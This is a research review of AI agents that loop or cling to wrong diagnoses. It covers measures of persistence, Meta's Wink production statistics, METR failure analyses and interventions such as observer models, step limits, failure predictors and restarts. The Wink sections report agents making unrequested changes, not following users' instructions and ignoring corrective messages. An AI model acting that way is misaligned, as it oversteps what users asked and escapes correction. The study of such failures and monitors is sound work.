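Labels from human readers or model judges also need a check on their reliability. Most of these studies use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
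```

Kappa is unstable when a behaviour is rare and the sample is small. Suppose two people label 30 runs. Both find the behaviour in one run, both find it absent in 27, and each finds it in one other run where the other person does not. They agree on 93% of the runs, but kappa is only 0.46. If one of them changes a single label so that both find the behaviour in a second run, kappa rises to 0.78.

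Riddell and colleagues report an agreement figure of 0.92 from 30 runs. If failure to update belief occurred in one run out of ten, the sample would contain about three examples, so the overall figure could be high even if the reviewers disagreed about them. The paper also does not make clear whether 0.92 measures agreement between the two reviewers or between the reviewers and the judge.

The check in the SWE-agent study was even smaller, at 15 runs, so GPT-4o's true rate of agreement with the researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

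Zhao and colleagues' figures have a much firmer basis, because two people labelled every failed run. Their lowest kappa is 0.78, but they do not say which label it belongs to. It may be the label for the main behaviour after lock-in.

### Measuring how long a belief survives

None of the six measures shows how long an agent keeps a belief after seeing evidence against it, although this comes closest to the definition of persistence. A sound measure would record the belief, the first output that contradicts it and the step at which the agent drops it. The delay would be:

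```
delay = step at which the belief is dropped
        - first step at which the agent holds the belief and has seen the contradicting output
```

In the 12-step log, the error at step 2 already pointed to a missing library, but the agent's edit at step 3 shows that it blamed the timeout. Its attempted installation at step 10, after a delay of seven steps, shows that it had changed its mind.

This measure would separate two runs that lock-in does not distinguish. In the website run described earlier, the 21 steps before the first clear contradiction would not count. In the `sudo` run, the agent had seen output that contradicted its belief by step 3 but kept the belief for at least seven more steps, which would count.

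The `sudo` run ended before the agent dropped its belief, so its true delay is unknown. Leaving such runs out would remove the most persistent agents. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before some patients have recovered. Their standard solution, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, would work here. It finds the share of beliefs still under observation that agents keep at each delay, then multiplies these shares together across delays.

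Suppose agents drop three beliefs after one, one and three steps, and two other runs end after two and five steps with the belief still in place. The average for the dropped beliefs is 1.7 steps, which suggests quick correction. By the Kaplan-Meier estimate, 60% of the beliefs survive the first step (three of five) and 30% survive the third, because agents drop one of the two beliefs still under observation at that step. The method assumes that runs do not end because of the persistence, so the estimate would be biased if a detector for stuck agents had stopped the two runs that ended with the belief in place.

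The measure should also record when agents drop correct beliefs. Otherwise, an agent that abandoned every idea at the first odd result would get a perfect score. Tool output can be misleading, as when an operations agent tests a healthy service on the wrong port. The agent is then right to keep a well-supported diagnosis.

Existing studies record parts of this. The judge used by Riddell and colleagues must find a claim and the later evidence against it, but it gives only a yes or no for the whole run. Zhao and colleagues report whether an agent responded to any error signal, but not how long it took to respond. They measure recovery time from the mistake itself, which may come long before any evidence of it.

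*The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025) comes close to measuring persistence for repeated actions. It uses a model judge, which is instructed to count an action as repetitive only if it is identical or equivalent to an earlier one, comes after negative feedback from the environment and does not advance the task. One example in the instructions, reopening a drawer after learning that it is empty, meets this definition. Another example, checking an inventory several times when nothing has been added, involves no obvious negative feedback, so a judge might apply the rule inconsistently. The judge lists the repeated steps but does not identify the agent's belief behind them.

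Annotators would find an agent's belief the hardest part to record, because agents often act on assumptions they never write down. A researcher could avoid this problem by giving an agent a task with a tempting wrong diagnosis, arranging for a particular command to return output that rules it out, and counting the steps until the agent stops acting on that diagnosis. The researcher would know the belief and the evidence in advance, and could repeat the test with different models, scaffolds and step limits.

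## How common is it in daily use, and do newer models do it less?

A model judge found loops in about one in 20 coding-agent trajectories from ordinary work at Meta. Newer models are not consistently less likely to persist with failed approaches. Repeated failed actions explained far fewer of o1's failures than of an older GPT-4's, but loops were more common with Claude Opus 4.5 than with the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5. For models released since mid-2026, the evidence is mostly descriptive or comes from tests outside coding.

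### Coding agents at Meta

Benchmark figures are a poor guide to daily use, where people choose the tasks and can interrupt the agent. *Wink*, published in February 2026, has the best figures for daily use. Meta's developers use its agent inside a code editor to explain, write and review code.

The researchers first read hundreds of trajectories that users had marked with "Dislike", to learn what went wrong. They then had a language model look for four kinds of misbehaviour in a random sample of about 42,900 trajectories from five weeks of use:

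| Misbehaviour | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 6,827 | 15.95% |
| Tool call failure | 6,001 | 14.02% |
| Unrequested changes | 2,833 | 6.62% |
| Loop | 2,232 | 5.21% |
| Any of the four | 12,499 | 29.2% |

For a developer who starts ten conversations a day, a rate of 5.21% would mean a loop about every two days.

A loop here is a cycle of repetitive actions or reasoning with little or no progress. The signs include three or more identical or similar tool calls in a row, repeated edits to the same file, and long reasoning that leads nowhere. The repeats don't have to be exact, so an agent that keeps failing to fix its own syntax error counts as looping even if every edit is different. The 5.21% therefore probably includes some attempts to fix the wrong cause. It may also include some ordinary work, such as reading three parts of a long file, if the judge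 gave more weight to repetition than to progress.

The researchers required the judge to have a precision of at least 80%, but they do not report its recall. The true share of trajectories with a loop depends on both:

```
true share = flagged share x precision / recall
```

If the judge had 80% precision and perfect recall, the true share would be 4.2%. If it had the same precision but detected only half of the loops, the true share would be 8.3%.

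Precision also depends on how common loops are in the logs used to test the judge. Suppose a judge catches 80% of loops and wrongly flags 2% of other trajectories. If half of the test logs contain loops, its precision is 98%. In daily traffic where only 4% of trajectories contain loops, its precision falls to 62.5%. It would then flag 5.1% of all trajectories, which is close to Meta's figure.

Tool call failures overlap with persistence because the category includes repeated misuse of a tool, such as sending invalid arguments without correcting them, or ignoring a failed call and continuing with the same strategy. If an agent calls a nonexistent tool, reads the error and keeps calling it, its behavior fits the definitions of both a loop and a tool call failure.

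About 65% of the trajectories with tool call failures showed no other misbehaviour, so at most about 2,100 of them also contained a loop. So between 14% and 19% of all trajectories had a loop, a tool call failure or both. This range doesn't measure persistence, because some agents may have misused a tool in a different way each time. Some of the failures may also have resulted from an earlier mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that invalid actions were the most common mistakes in long runs, but mostly followed from an earlier error.

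The rates may differ at other companies. Meta's agent can use more than a thousand tools. Many of these are internal, so a model trained largely on public code will have seen few examples of how to call them. *Wink* covers only coding, and there seems to be no comparable production figure for operations agents.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

*Wink* also compares the two models in use at Meta:

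| Misbehaviour | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 2.18% | 3.59% | +1.41 |
| Tool call failure | 10.99% | 11.08% | +0.09 |
| Unrequested changes | 6.55% | 5.20% | -1.35 |
| Did not follow instructions | 18.69% | 13.19% | -5.50 |

Opus 4.5 followed instructions better, but its looping rate was about 65% higher. The difference in tool call failures could easily be due to chance, while the other three differences are statistically significant. Both models had looping rates below the full sample's 5.21%, so that sample must have included other models, or the comparison used different trajectories.

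The difference could be statistically significant and still reflect users giving the two models different work. Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, and developers may have saved it for harder problems. For example, the published rates would result if both models looped in 1% of easy tasks and 6% of hard ones, and 24% of Sonnet's tasks and 52% of Opus's were hard. That would be a big difference in use, but it is possible if users could choose between the models.

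Harder tasks should also have made instructions harder to follow, yet Opus did better on that measure. Opus may have improved enough to outweigh the harder tasks, or its tasks may not have been harder. *Wink* does not report the number of trajectories for each model or match them by task, so its figures cannot show which explanation is right.

The tasks may also have differed in length. If an agent has the same chance *h* of starting a loop at every step, the chance that a run of *n* steps contains a loop is 1 - (1 - *h*)^*n*. With *h* at 0.1%, about 2.5% of 25-step runs would contain a loop. An agent with half that chance per step would still loop in 4.9% of 100-step runs. A newer model could be less likely to start a loop at each step and still loop in a larger share of its runs, because people trust it with longer tasks.

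The chance of a repeat probably isn't constant during a run. Chen and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B had its full history, 2.3% of its first five steps were exact repeats, compared with 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. Only longer runs reach those later steps, and those runs may be on harder tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, describes a similar result for software agents, which repeated failed tool calls more often as conversations grew longer.

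A fair comparison would assign a model to each conversation at random and report loops per step as well as per trajectory. Meta could do this, since it already split its live traffic at random to test the intervention in *Wink*.

### Why GPT-4 and o1 failed

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled failed runs by GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) and o1, which OpenAI released about a year later. They labelled each one by hand with a single cause of failure.

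| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The first category covers agents that keep doing something unproductive, such as running a command that always returns an error, without trying another approach. This is close to this report's definition of persistence. The category's share fell from 39% of failures for GPT-4 to 6% for o1, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 400 such comparisons. With samples of this size, though, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 56% for GPT-4 and from 2% to 20% for o1.

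These are shares of failed runs only. Because o1 completed more tasks, failures from repetition must have fallen even further as a share of all runs. The tasks o1 failed were also harder on average, which makes the drop more impressive if hard tasks make loops more likely.

But the two models used different scaffolds. GPT-4 wrote one command at a time, and the scaffold ran it. METR switched to a scaffold called triframe for o1 because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback from its environment. In triframe, the model wrote a plan and proposed six commands, three based on the plan and three not based on it. The model then scored every command twice, and the scaffold ran the one with the highest average. An agent that has to consider six options, half of them not based on its current plan, seems less likely to repeat a failed command, so some of the improvement may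 come from triframe.

Kwa and colleagues also report that recovery from mistakes began to improve with GPT-4o, which used the same scaffold as GPT-4. In one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a misplaced backslash, tried many times to fix the resulting errors and eventually gave up. On the same task and scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place and failed several times to repair the file with `sed`, a command-line text editor. It then rewrote the whole file, which worked. The researchers chose some of the task groups they read because newer models did better on them, so these examples illustrate improved recovery but don't establish how common it is.

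Abandoning the task too early caused half of o1's failures, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's. Each failed run is counted under only one cause, so a fall in one category must raise the share of others. But the number of abandoned runs also doubled, in samples of similar size, so o1 may have avoided some loops by giving up.

### Longer tasks and recovery from errors

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In 2026, Rahman and colleagues cited an estimate that it doubles roughly every six months.

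Almost every long task involves some errors, so an agent that couldn't recover from them would struggle with long tasks. Longer horizons therefore suggest better recovery, and Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the likely reasons for the increase. But an agent can also complete longer tasks by making fewer mistakes.

Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step and *r* the chance that the agent recovers from it. If any unrecovered error is fatal, then:

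```
chance of completing n steps = (1 - e x (1 - r))^n
```

An agent with a 2% error rate and no recovery completes a 34-step task about half the time. Halving its error rate to 1% raises that length to 69 steps, and so does keeping the 2% rate but recovering from half of the errors. The two improved agents would have the same time horizon, although only the second had become better at changing course.

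The horizon also doesn't show how an agent fails. An agent that stops immediately after an unrecoverable error and one that spends another 200 steps on the same idea both count as failures.

### Models released in 2026

Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, given its full history, repeated an identical call in 21.3% of CodeGym runs, and Gemini 3.1 Flash did so in 40.0%. The rates given earlier were 34% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 29% for the older Qwen3-8B. Two of the three newer Gemini models therefore repeated calls more often than Qwen3-8B, although Flash-Lite completed far more of the tasks (57% compared with 32%).

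Summarising the history made even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of these models, repeat itself much more. On the 139 tasks where the scaffold summarised its history, it looped in 61.9% of runs, compared with 33.1% on the same tasks with the full history. The scaffold summarised after only 1,400 tokens (about a thousand words), far earlier than a coding scaffold normally would.

Other studies of recent models describe repetition without measuring how often agents repeated failed actions. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, Gemini 3.5 Flash ran out of steps in search loops and GPT-5.6 Luna kept reopening images it had already inspected. GPT-5.6 Terra did not loop but sometimes stopped before finishing. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the 20-step limit on 41% of tasks. *CLASHarness* attributes this to repeated checks on the status of other agents, but those checks made up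 only 3.3% of the model's actions, less than one per task, so they can explain only a small part of the problem.

OpenAI's newer models often fail by stopping too early, as o1 did. *Odysseys* (2026), a test of web agents, found that GPT-5.4 scored zero on seven tasks. On four of them, it wrote a detailed, correct plan but ended the run after a few steps. In the game-programming tasks of *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped once it had dealt with the problems named in the task. Claude Opus 5 usually looked for other problems on its own and had no dominant type of failure.

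*LifeVal* (2026) compares five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, on 169 consumer tasks. Only GPT-5.2 ran out of tokens before giving an answer. GPT-6 Astra more often left a required action undone or reported that it could not find or verify information. These results fit a shift from carrying on too long to stopping too soon, but a run can use up its tokens without looping.

GPT-6 Astra can still get stuck, at least when navigating simulated buildings. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) checked 1,103 batches of moves and found 11 in which the agent tried to go forward but its view did not change. These occurred in ten runs, six of which later succeeded. In one of the failures, eight forward moves left the view unchanged, and the agent eventually reached its 500-action limit 35 metres from its goal. It failed that task in all three runs at the highest reasoning setting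 but completed it in two runs at a medium setting.

Scaffolds also limit how much looping researchers can observe. The one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) warns the agent after five identical calls in a row and ends the run if an identical call fails eight times in a row. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, summaries of long sessions can leave out why a fix failed, but in Codex, Astra can now keep notes that remain available when its context fills up. If Astra repeats itself less in Codex, these notes may be part of the reason.

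None of the sources cited here gives a rate of repeated failure in coding for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Fable 5.1. The closest figures come from *OSWorld-Science*, described earlier, in which three of these models each repeated at most 9% of their replies. System cards, the long reports that companies publish with new models, may contain better figures. However, the summary of agent safety tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 covers malicious use, influence campaigns and hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads, but not persistence.

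Outside researchers can count an agent's repeated commands, but ignored evidence is harder to study in leading models. *GameXpert-Bench* notes that companies generally do not release these models' full reasoning, so its analysis relies on summaries, visible messages and actions. These records can show that an agent continued after a contradictory result without showing whether it noticed the contradiction.

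## Does breaking a loop get the task done?

Breaking a loop often doesn't get the task done. In the most direct test on a coding agent, warning the agent and forcing it to change commands sharply reduced repetition but did not increase the number of tasks it solved. Interventions have worked better when they also gave the agent something new, such as a stronger model's next move or the edits from an abandoned attempt. Stopping runs early saves tokens but ends some runs that would have succeeded.

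### Warnings and forced changes of command

Yang and colleagues tried to stop SWE-agent-LM-32B, the trained model that often paged through files until it reached a limit, from repeating itself. They changed the scaffold so that it responded more strongly as a streak of the same base command grew:

| Response | File views in a row | Other commands in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Add a warning to the tool output | 4 | 6 |
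| Have the model choose again, up to ten times, until the command differs | 6 | 8 |
| Also insert a message or make the model's choices more random | 7 | 9 |

The warning told the agent to try different commands and suggested the search tools `find` and `grep`.

Repetition fell sharply, but the model solved 192 of the 500 tasks (38.4%), compared with an average of 201 (40.2%) over six ordinary runs. That nine-task difference could easily be due to chance. Variations on the method gave similar results.

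The lack of improvement is informative because the resolve rate had so much room to rise. The figures given earlier imply that about half of the runs without a streak of at least ten actions succeeded. If loops alone had held back the affected runs, breaking them would have raised the resolve rate to about 50%. Yang and colleagues suggest that repetition may be a symptom of the model's difficulty with a task rather than a separate cause of failure.

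Better advice might still have helped. Forcing a model to use a different command does not tell it where the bug is. The richer messages between the parts of the OpenRCA agent, described earlier, similarly reduced errors but produced few more correct diagnoses.

### Corrective messages at Meta

In *Wink*, a second model, the observer, checks the coding agent's trajectory for misbehaviour at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working. If the observer finds a problem, it writes short instructions, and the scaffold inserts them into the agent's conversation without showing them to the user. For example, an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file gets a message telling it to use the contents already in its history.

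To measure recovery, the researchers gave a model judge the trajectory up to the message and the next 15 steps. An agent counted as recovered if it made clear progress and did not repeat the specific misbehaviour, so it could recover and still fail the task.

| Misbehaviour | Recovered after one message | Recovered in trajectories with several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems (loops) | 94.3% of 963 | 73.8% of 2,414 |
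| Tool call failures | 91.6% of 2,604 | 87.9% of 1,531 |
| Departures from the user's request | 87.8% of 1,627 | 78.5% of 1,415 |
| All | 90.9% of 5,194 | 79.1% of 5,360 |

The 94.3% figure overstates how often agents recover from loops, because that column includes only trajectories where the observer saw no reason to send another message. About 71% of the trajectories with loops received several messages, a larger share than for any other misbehaviour. Across both columns, agents recovered from loops in 80% of cases.

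The researchers checked tens of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that 85.7% of the recoveries it reported were correct. If that rate held for loops, the true recovery rate after one message would be between 81% and 87%.

Recovery rates alone cannot show that the messages worked, because agents sometimes escape a loop by themselves. The researchers saw this happen when a message arrived late. In a separate test, they ran the observer every five steps on 711 trajectories without sending messages and on 759 with messages. It found misbehaviour in 18.6% of checks without messages and 15.1% with them. The messages could reduce only later detections, because the first detection in a trajectory always comes before any message.

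The strongest evidence comes from a 15-day experiment in which the researchers randomly divided live traffic into two halves and turned on the messages for one of them:

| Measure | Relative change with messages |
|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | -4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) |
| Tokens per session | -5.3% |
| Engineer interventions per session | -4.2% |
| Agent running time per session | -4.3% (not statistically significant) |

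These averages include sessions in which the observer found nothing wrong, so the effect on the other sessions was probably larger. But the researchers do not report whether agents completed more tasks. A session can use fewer tokens because the agent finished sooner or because it gave up, and engineers may intervene less because the work is going well or because they have abandoned it.

The researchers also read a sample of the trajectories in which agents did not recover. In 37% of them, the agent ignored the message, and in 22% it ended the task too early. Other causes included faulty tools (19%) and difficult conflicts between versions of the code (11%).

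### Why a reminder can leave the diagnosis untouched

Suppose that the agent in the earlier 12-step example, whose test fails because a library is missing, gets a reminder after step 9:

```
step 9   run test                         -> No module named 'examplelib'
         reminder: this test keeps failing; stop repeating it and try something else
step 10  edit config.toml: timeout = 60   -> saved
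step 11  edit settings.py: retries = 5    -> saved
step 12  edit config.toml: timeout = 120  -> saved
```

The agent has followed the reminder, and a program that counts repeated commands would report that the loop had ended. But the agent still wrongly assumes that the test fails because something is too slow, and the reminder did not identify that error.

A message can do more if it supplies a missing fact. In one case from *Wink*, the agent called the command line with the wrong arguments, and the observer told it to run `activate.sh` before the tests. The command then worked. In the invented case, a useful message would tell the agent to check whether the library was installed. But to write that message, the observer would have to diagnose the problem, which is much harder than noticing identical commands. If the observer is wrong, its message could lead the agent to abandon a correct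 diagnosis.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, measured the effect of corrective messages on solved tasks. (This is a different team from the one behind *Cloud-OpsBench*.) They tested an earlier method, SWE-PRM, in which Claude Sonnet 4 watches for common errors and sends the agent corrections:

| Agent's model | Resolve rate without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
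| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% |

The messages helped the weakest model and seem to have hurt the strongest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the messages disrupt a capable model's own reasoning. The test set had only 100 tasks, so differences of three or four points are uncertain even when averaged over five runs.

### Handing control to another model

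Yu and colleagues respond to a loop by temporarily switching models. Jev, their fast action-picking model, normally controls the agent. If Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same state, the scaffold blocks the action and lets a larger language model choose up to two actions before returning control to Jev. The larger model receives the goal, the history and a list of confirmed facts.

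In the microwave task described earlier, the larger model took the uncooled tomato out, and Jev then completed the task at step 34.

The researchers also tested a simpler method that replaces a repeated action with the action Jev ranks next, without help from another model. The last two rows below are averages over seven larger models:

| Set-up | Household | Map | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
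| Jev, with its next choice in place of a repeat | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, with a larger model after each loop | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Larger model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

On the map tasks, the simpler method reduced excess repeats from 5,462 to 42, but Jev still solved only 62 of the 100 tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the larger model, the agent made more excess repeats (282) but solved 97 tasks, because the larger model chose actions that advanced the task.

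Ending a loop can also give an agent time to fail in another way. In the cooking games, replacing repeats with Jev's next choice reduced the number of runs that reached the step limit from 43 to 21. The agent won only 12 more games, and its losses from irreversible mistakes rose from 3 to 13. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it made every decision, but only 83 when it took over after loops. In the other 17, Jev had made an irreversible mistake before Astra took over.

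Handing a task from Jev to a larger model only after Jev looped reduced the average cost by 71% on the household tasks, 31% on the map tasks and 46% on the cooking games, compared with using the larger model throughout. This still cost more than using Jev alone. With GPT-6 Astra as the larger model, a household task cost about 5 cents, compared with 46 cents for GPT-6 Astra throughout and less than 1 cent for Jev alone.

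The timing of the handover seems to matter. The agent solved 99% of the map tasks when GLM-5.3 took over after loops, but 74% when GLM-5.3 took over at random moments for about the same total number of actions. Handover length may explain part of the difference, because the random handovers lasted one action and those after loops lasted up to two.

None of these were software tasks, and the larger models could solve nearly all of the games by themselves. A coding agent may already run on the strongest model available, leaving no better model to switch to.

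### What step and cost limits save

A limit on steps or cost ends every loop, but it also cuts off long runs that would have succeeded. SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 31 tasks after 40 steps or more, about 15% of its successes. A limit just below 40 steps would have saved roughly 35 steps in every run that continued to the 75-step limit, but it could have lost up to 31 solved tasks. The loss might have been smaller, because the scaffold submits unfinished edits when it stops a run, and some of those pass the tests.

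Token limits can remove even more successes. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 recorded runs from four pairings of a model and a scaffold. SWE-agent with Qwen3.5-122B solved about 47% of its tasks without a limit but only 29% within 75,000 tokens. (The two figures cover slightly different sets of tasks.)

Wang and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off on SWE-bench Verified. They trained a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, called FailFast, to read the task description and the agent's latest eight steps and predict whether the run would fail. They compared it with a rule that used only the number of steps. Both could be set to stop a chosen share of the runs that would have succeeded. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B:

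| Would-be successes stopped (target) | Step count: failing runs caught | Step count: tokens saved | FailFast: failing runs caught | FailFast: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.8% | 11.4% | 30.5% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 29.9% | 22.1% | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| 25% | 50.9% | 33.7% | 68.3% | 49.0% |

At the 5% setting, the resolve rate would fall from 66.6% to about 63%. At the 25% setting, it would fall to about 50% but save roughly half of the tokens. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a failed task matters to the user. FailFast saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens at the 5% setting across four models, including the closed model Gemini 3 Flash.

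### Can a monitor choose the right runs to stop?

A monitor can appear to predict which runs will fail when it is only detecting which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two Django tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor using only these success rates would rank a successful run above a failed one in 90% of comparisons across the two tasks, but it could not distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one on the same task.

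Srinivasan and colleagues tested predictors on that problem, including one that used the number of repeated commands among other features. After 20,000 tokens, the predictors picked the successful run from a pair of attempts on the same task about 50% of the time, no better than chance. On the largest set of runs, accuracy rose to 54% at 40,000 tokens and 56% at 60,000, but by then only 23% of the runs were still active.

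Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that, under a fixed token budget, stopping runs early is worthwhile only when this accuracy reaches about 84% to 93%. The early monitors they examined reached 50% to 55%. Some of FailFast's savings may therefore come from recognising hard tasks, which a user could also screen out before running them. But FailFast keeps checking throughout a run, and later steps can be more informative than the early ones were in these tests.

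### Starting again

Stopping a run to start another increases the chance of solving the task only if the new attempt has better prospects:

```
gain from restarting = chance that a new attempt succeeds within the remaining budget
                       - chance that the current attempt would have succeeded
```

Srinivasan and colleagues estimated this gain by replaying recorded runs. They stopped some runs at 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another recorded attempt on the same task, counting both attempts towards one budget. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, SWE-agent with Qwen3.5-122B solved 28.7% of tasks if every run continued, but 20.7% if the lower-scoring half restarted, which also used slightly more tokens. Continuing was better in 216 of 224 combinations of agent, budget and stopping rule, and tied in seven.

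These restarts happened at a fixed point, whether or not the agent was stuck, and nothing carried over to the new attempt. The results therefore don't rule out that restarting could help an agent that is clearly in a loop.

Wang and colleagues restarted stopped runs with a new agent that had a fresh budget and saw none of the old conversation. In one version, the agent also received the first attempt's edits, which it could inspect, apply or discard. With FailFast at the 25% setting, restarting from scratch raised Qwen3.6-27B's resolve rate from 66.6% to 66.8%, while restarting with the edits raised it to 71.8%. The edits mainly helped with runs that FailFast had stopped by mistake. Of those, 27.5% failed after a restart from scratch, compared with 8.8% when the agent had the edits.

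The researchers gave the new agent the old agent's edits instead of a written summary because summaries tended to commit the new agent to the old one's faulty reasoning. However, restarting with edits used 44% more tokens than ordinary single runs, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

### What would show a gain in solved tasks?

A convincing trial would start when a detector flags a loop. The researchers would copy the agent's history and the state of its computer, then continue one copy with no intervention, one with a general reminder, and one with a message or model that offers a new diagnosis. They would give every copy the same remaining budget, use tests hidden from the agent to check whether it solved the task, and report repetition separately. The experiment by Zhuang and colleagues on 50 stuck runs, described earlier, came close to this design because it compared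 ways of continuing from the same failed runs and counted completed tasks.

Comparing only the runs that set off the alarm also makes a real gain easier to detect. Suppose a quarter of runs contain a loop, and an intervention raises their success rate from 11% to 31%. The overall resolve rate would then rise by only five points, for example from 40% to 45%. A trial that compared all runs would need about 1,500 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A trial that compared only the runs with an alarm would need about 60 in each group.

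The trial should also include tasks that the agent cannot complete alone. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives the example of a bug in a program whose files the agent has no permission to change. The agent should check for a workaround and then report that it needs help. If every task were solvable, an intervention that made agents continue indefinitely could look better than it is.

Meta could run a similar trial on everyday work, because its observer can already detect misbehaviour without sending a message. It could randomize whether the observer sends one at each first detection, and record whether the engineer kept the agent's code.
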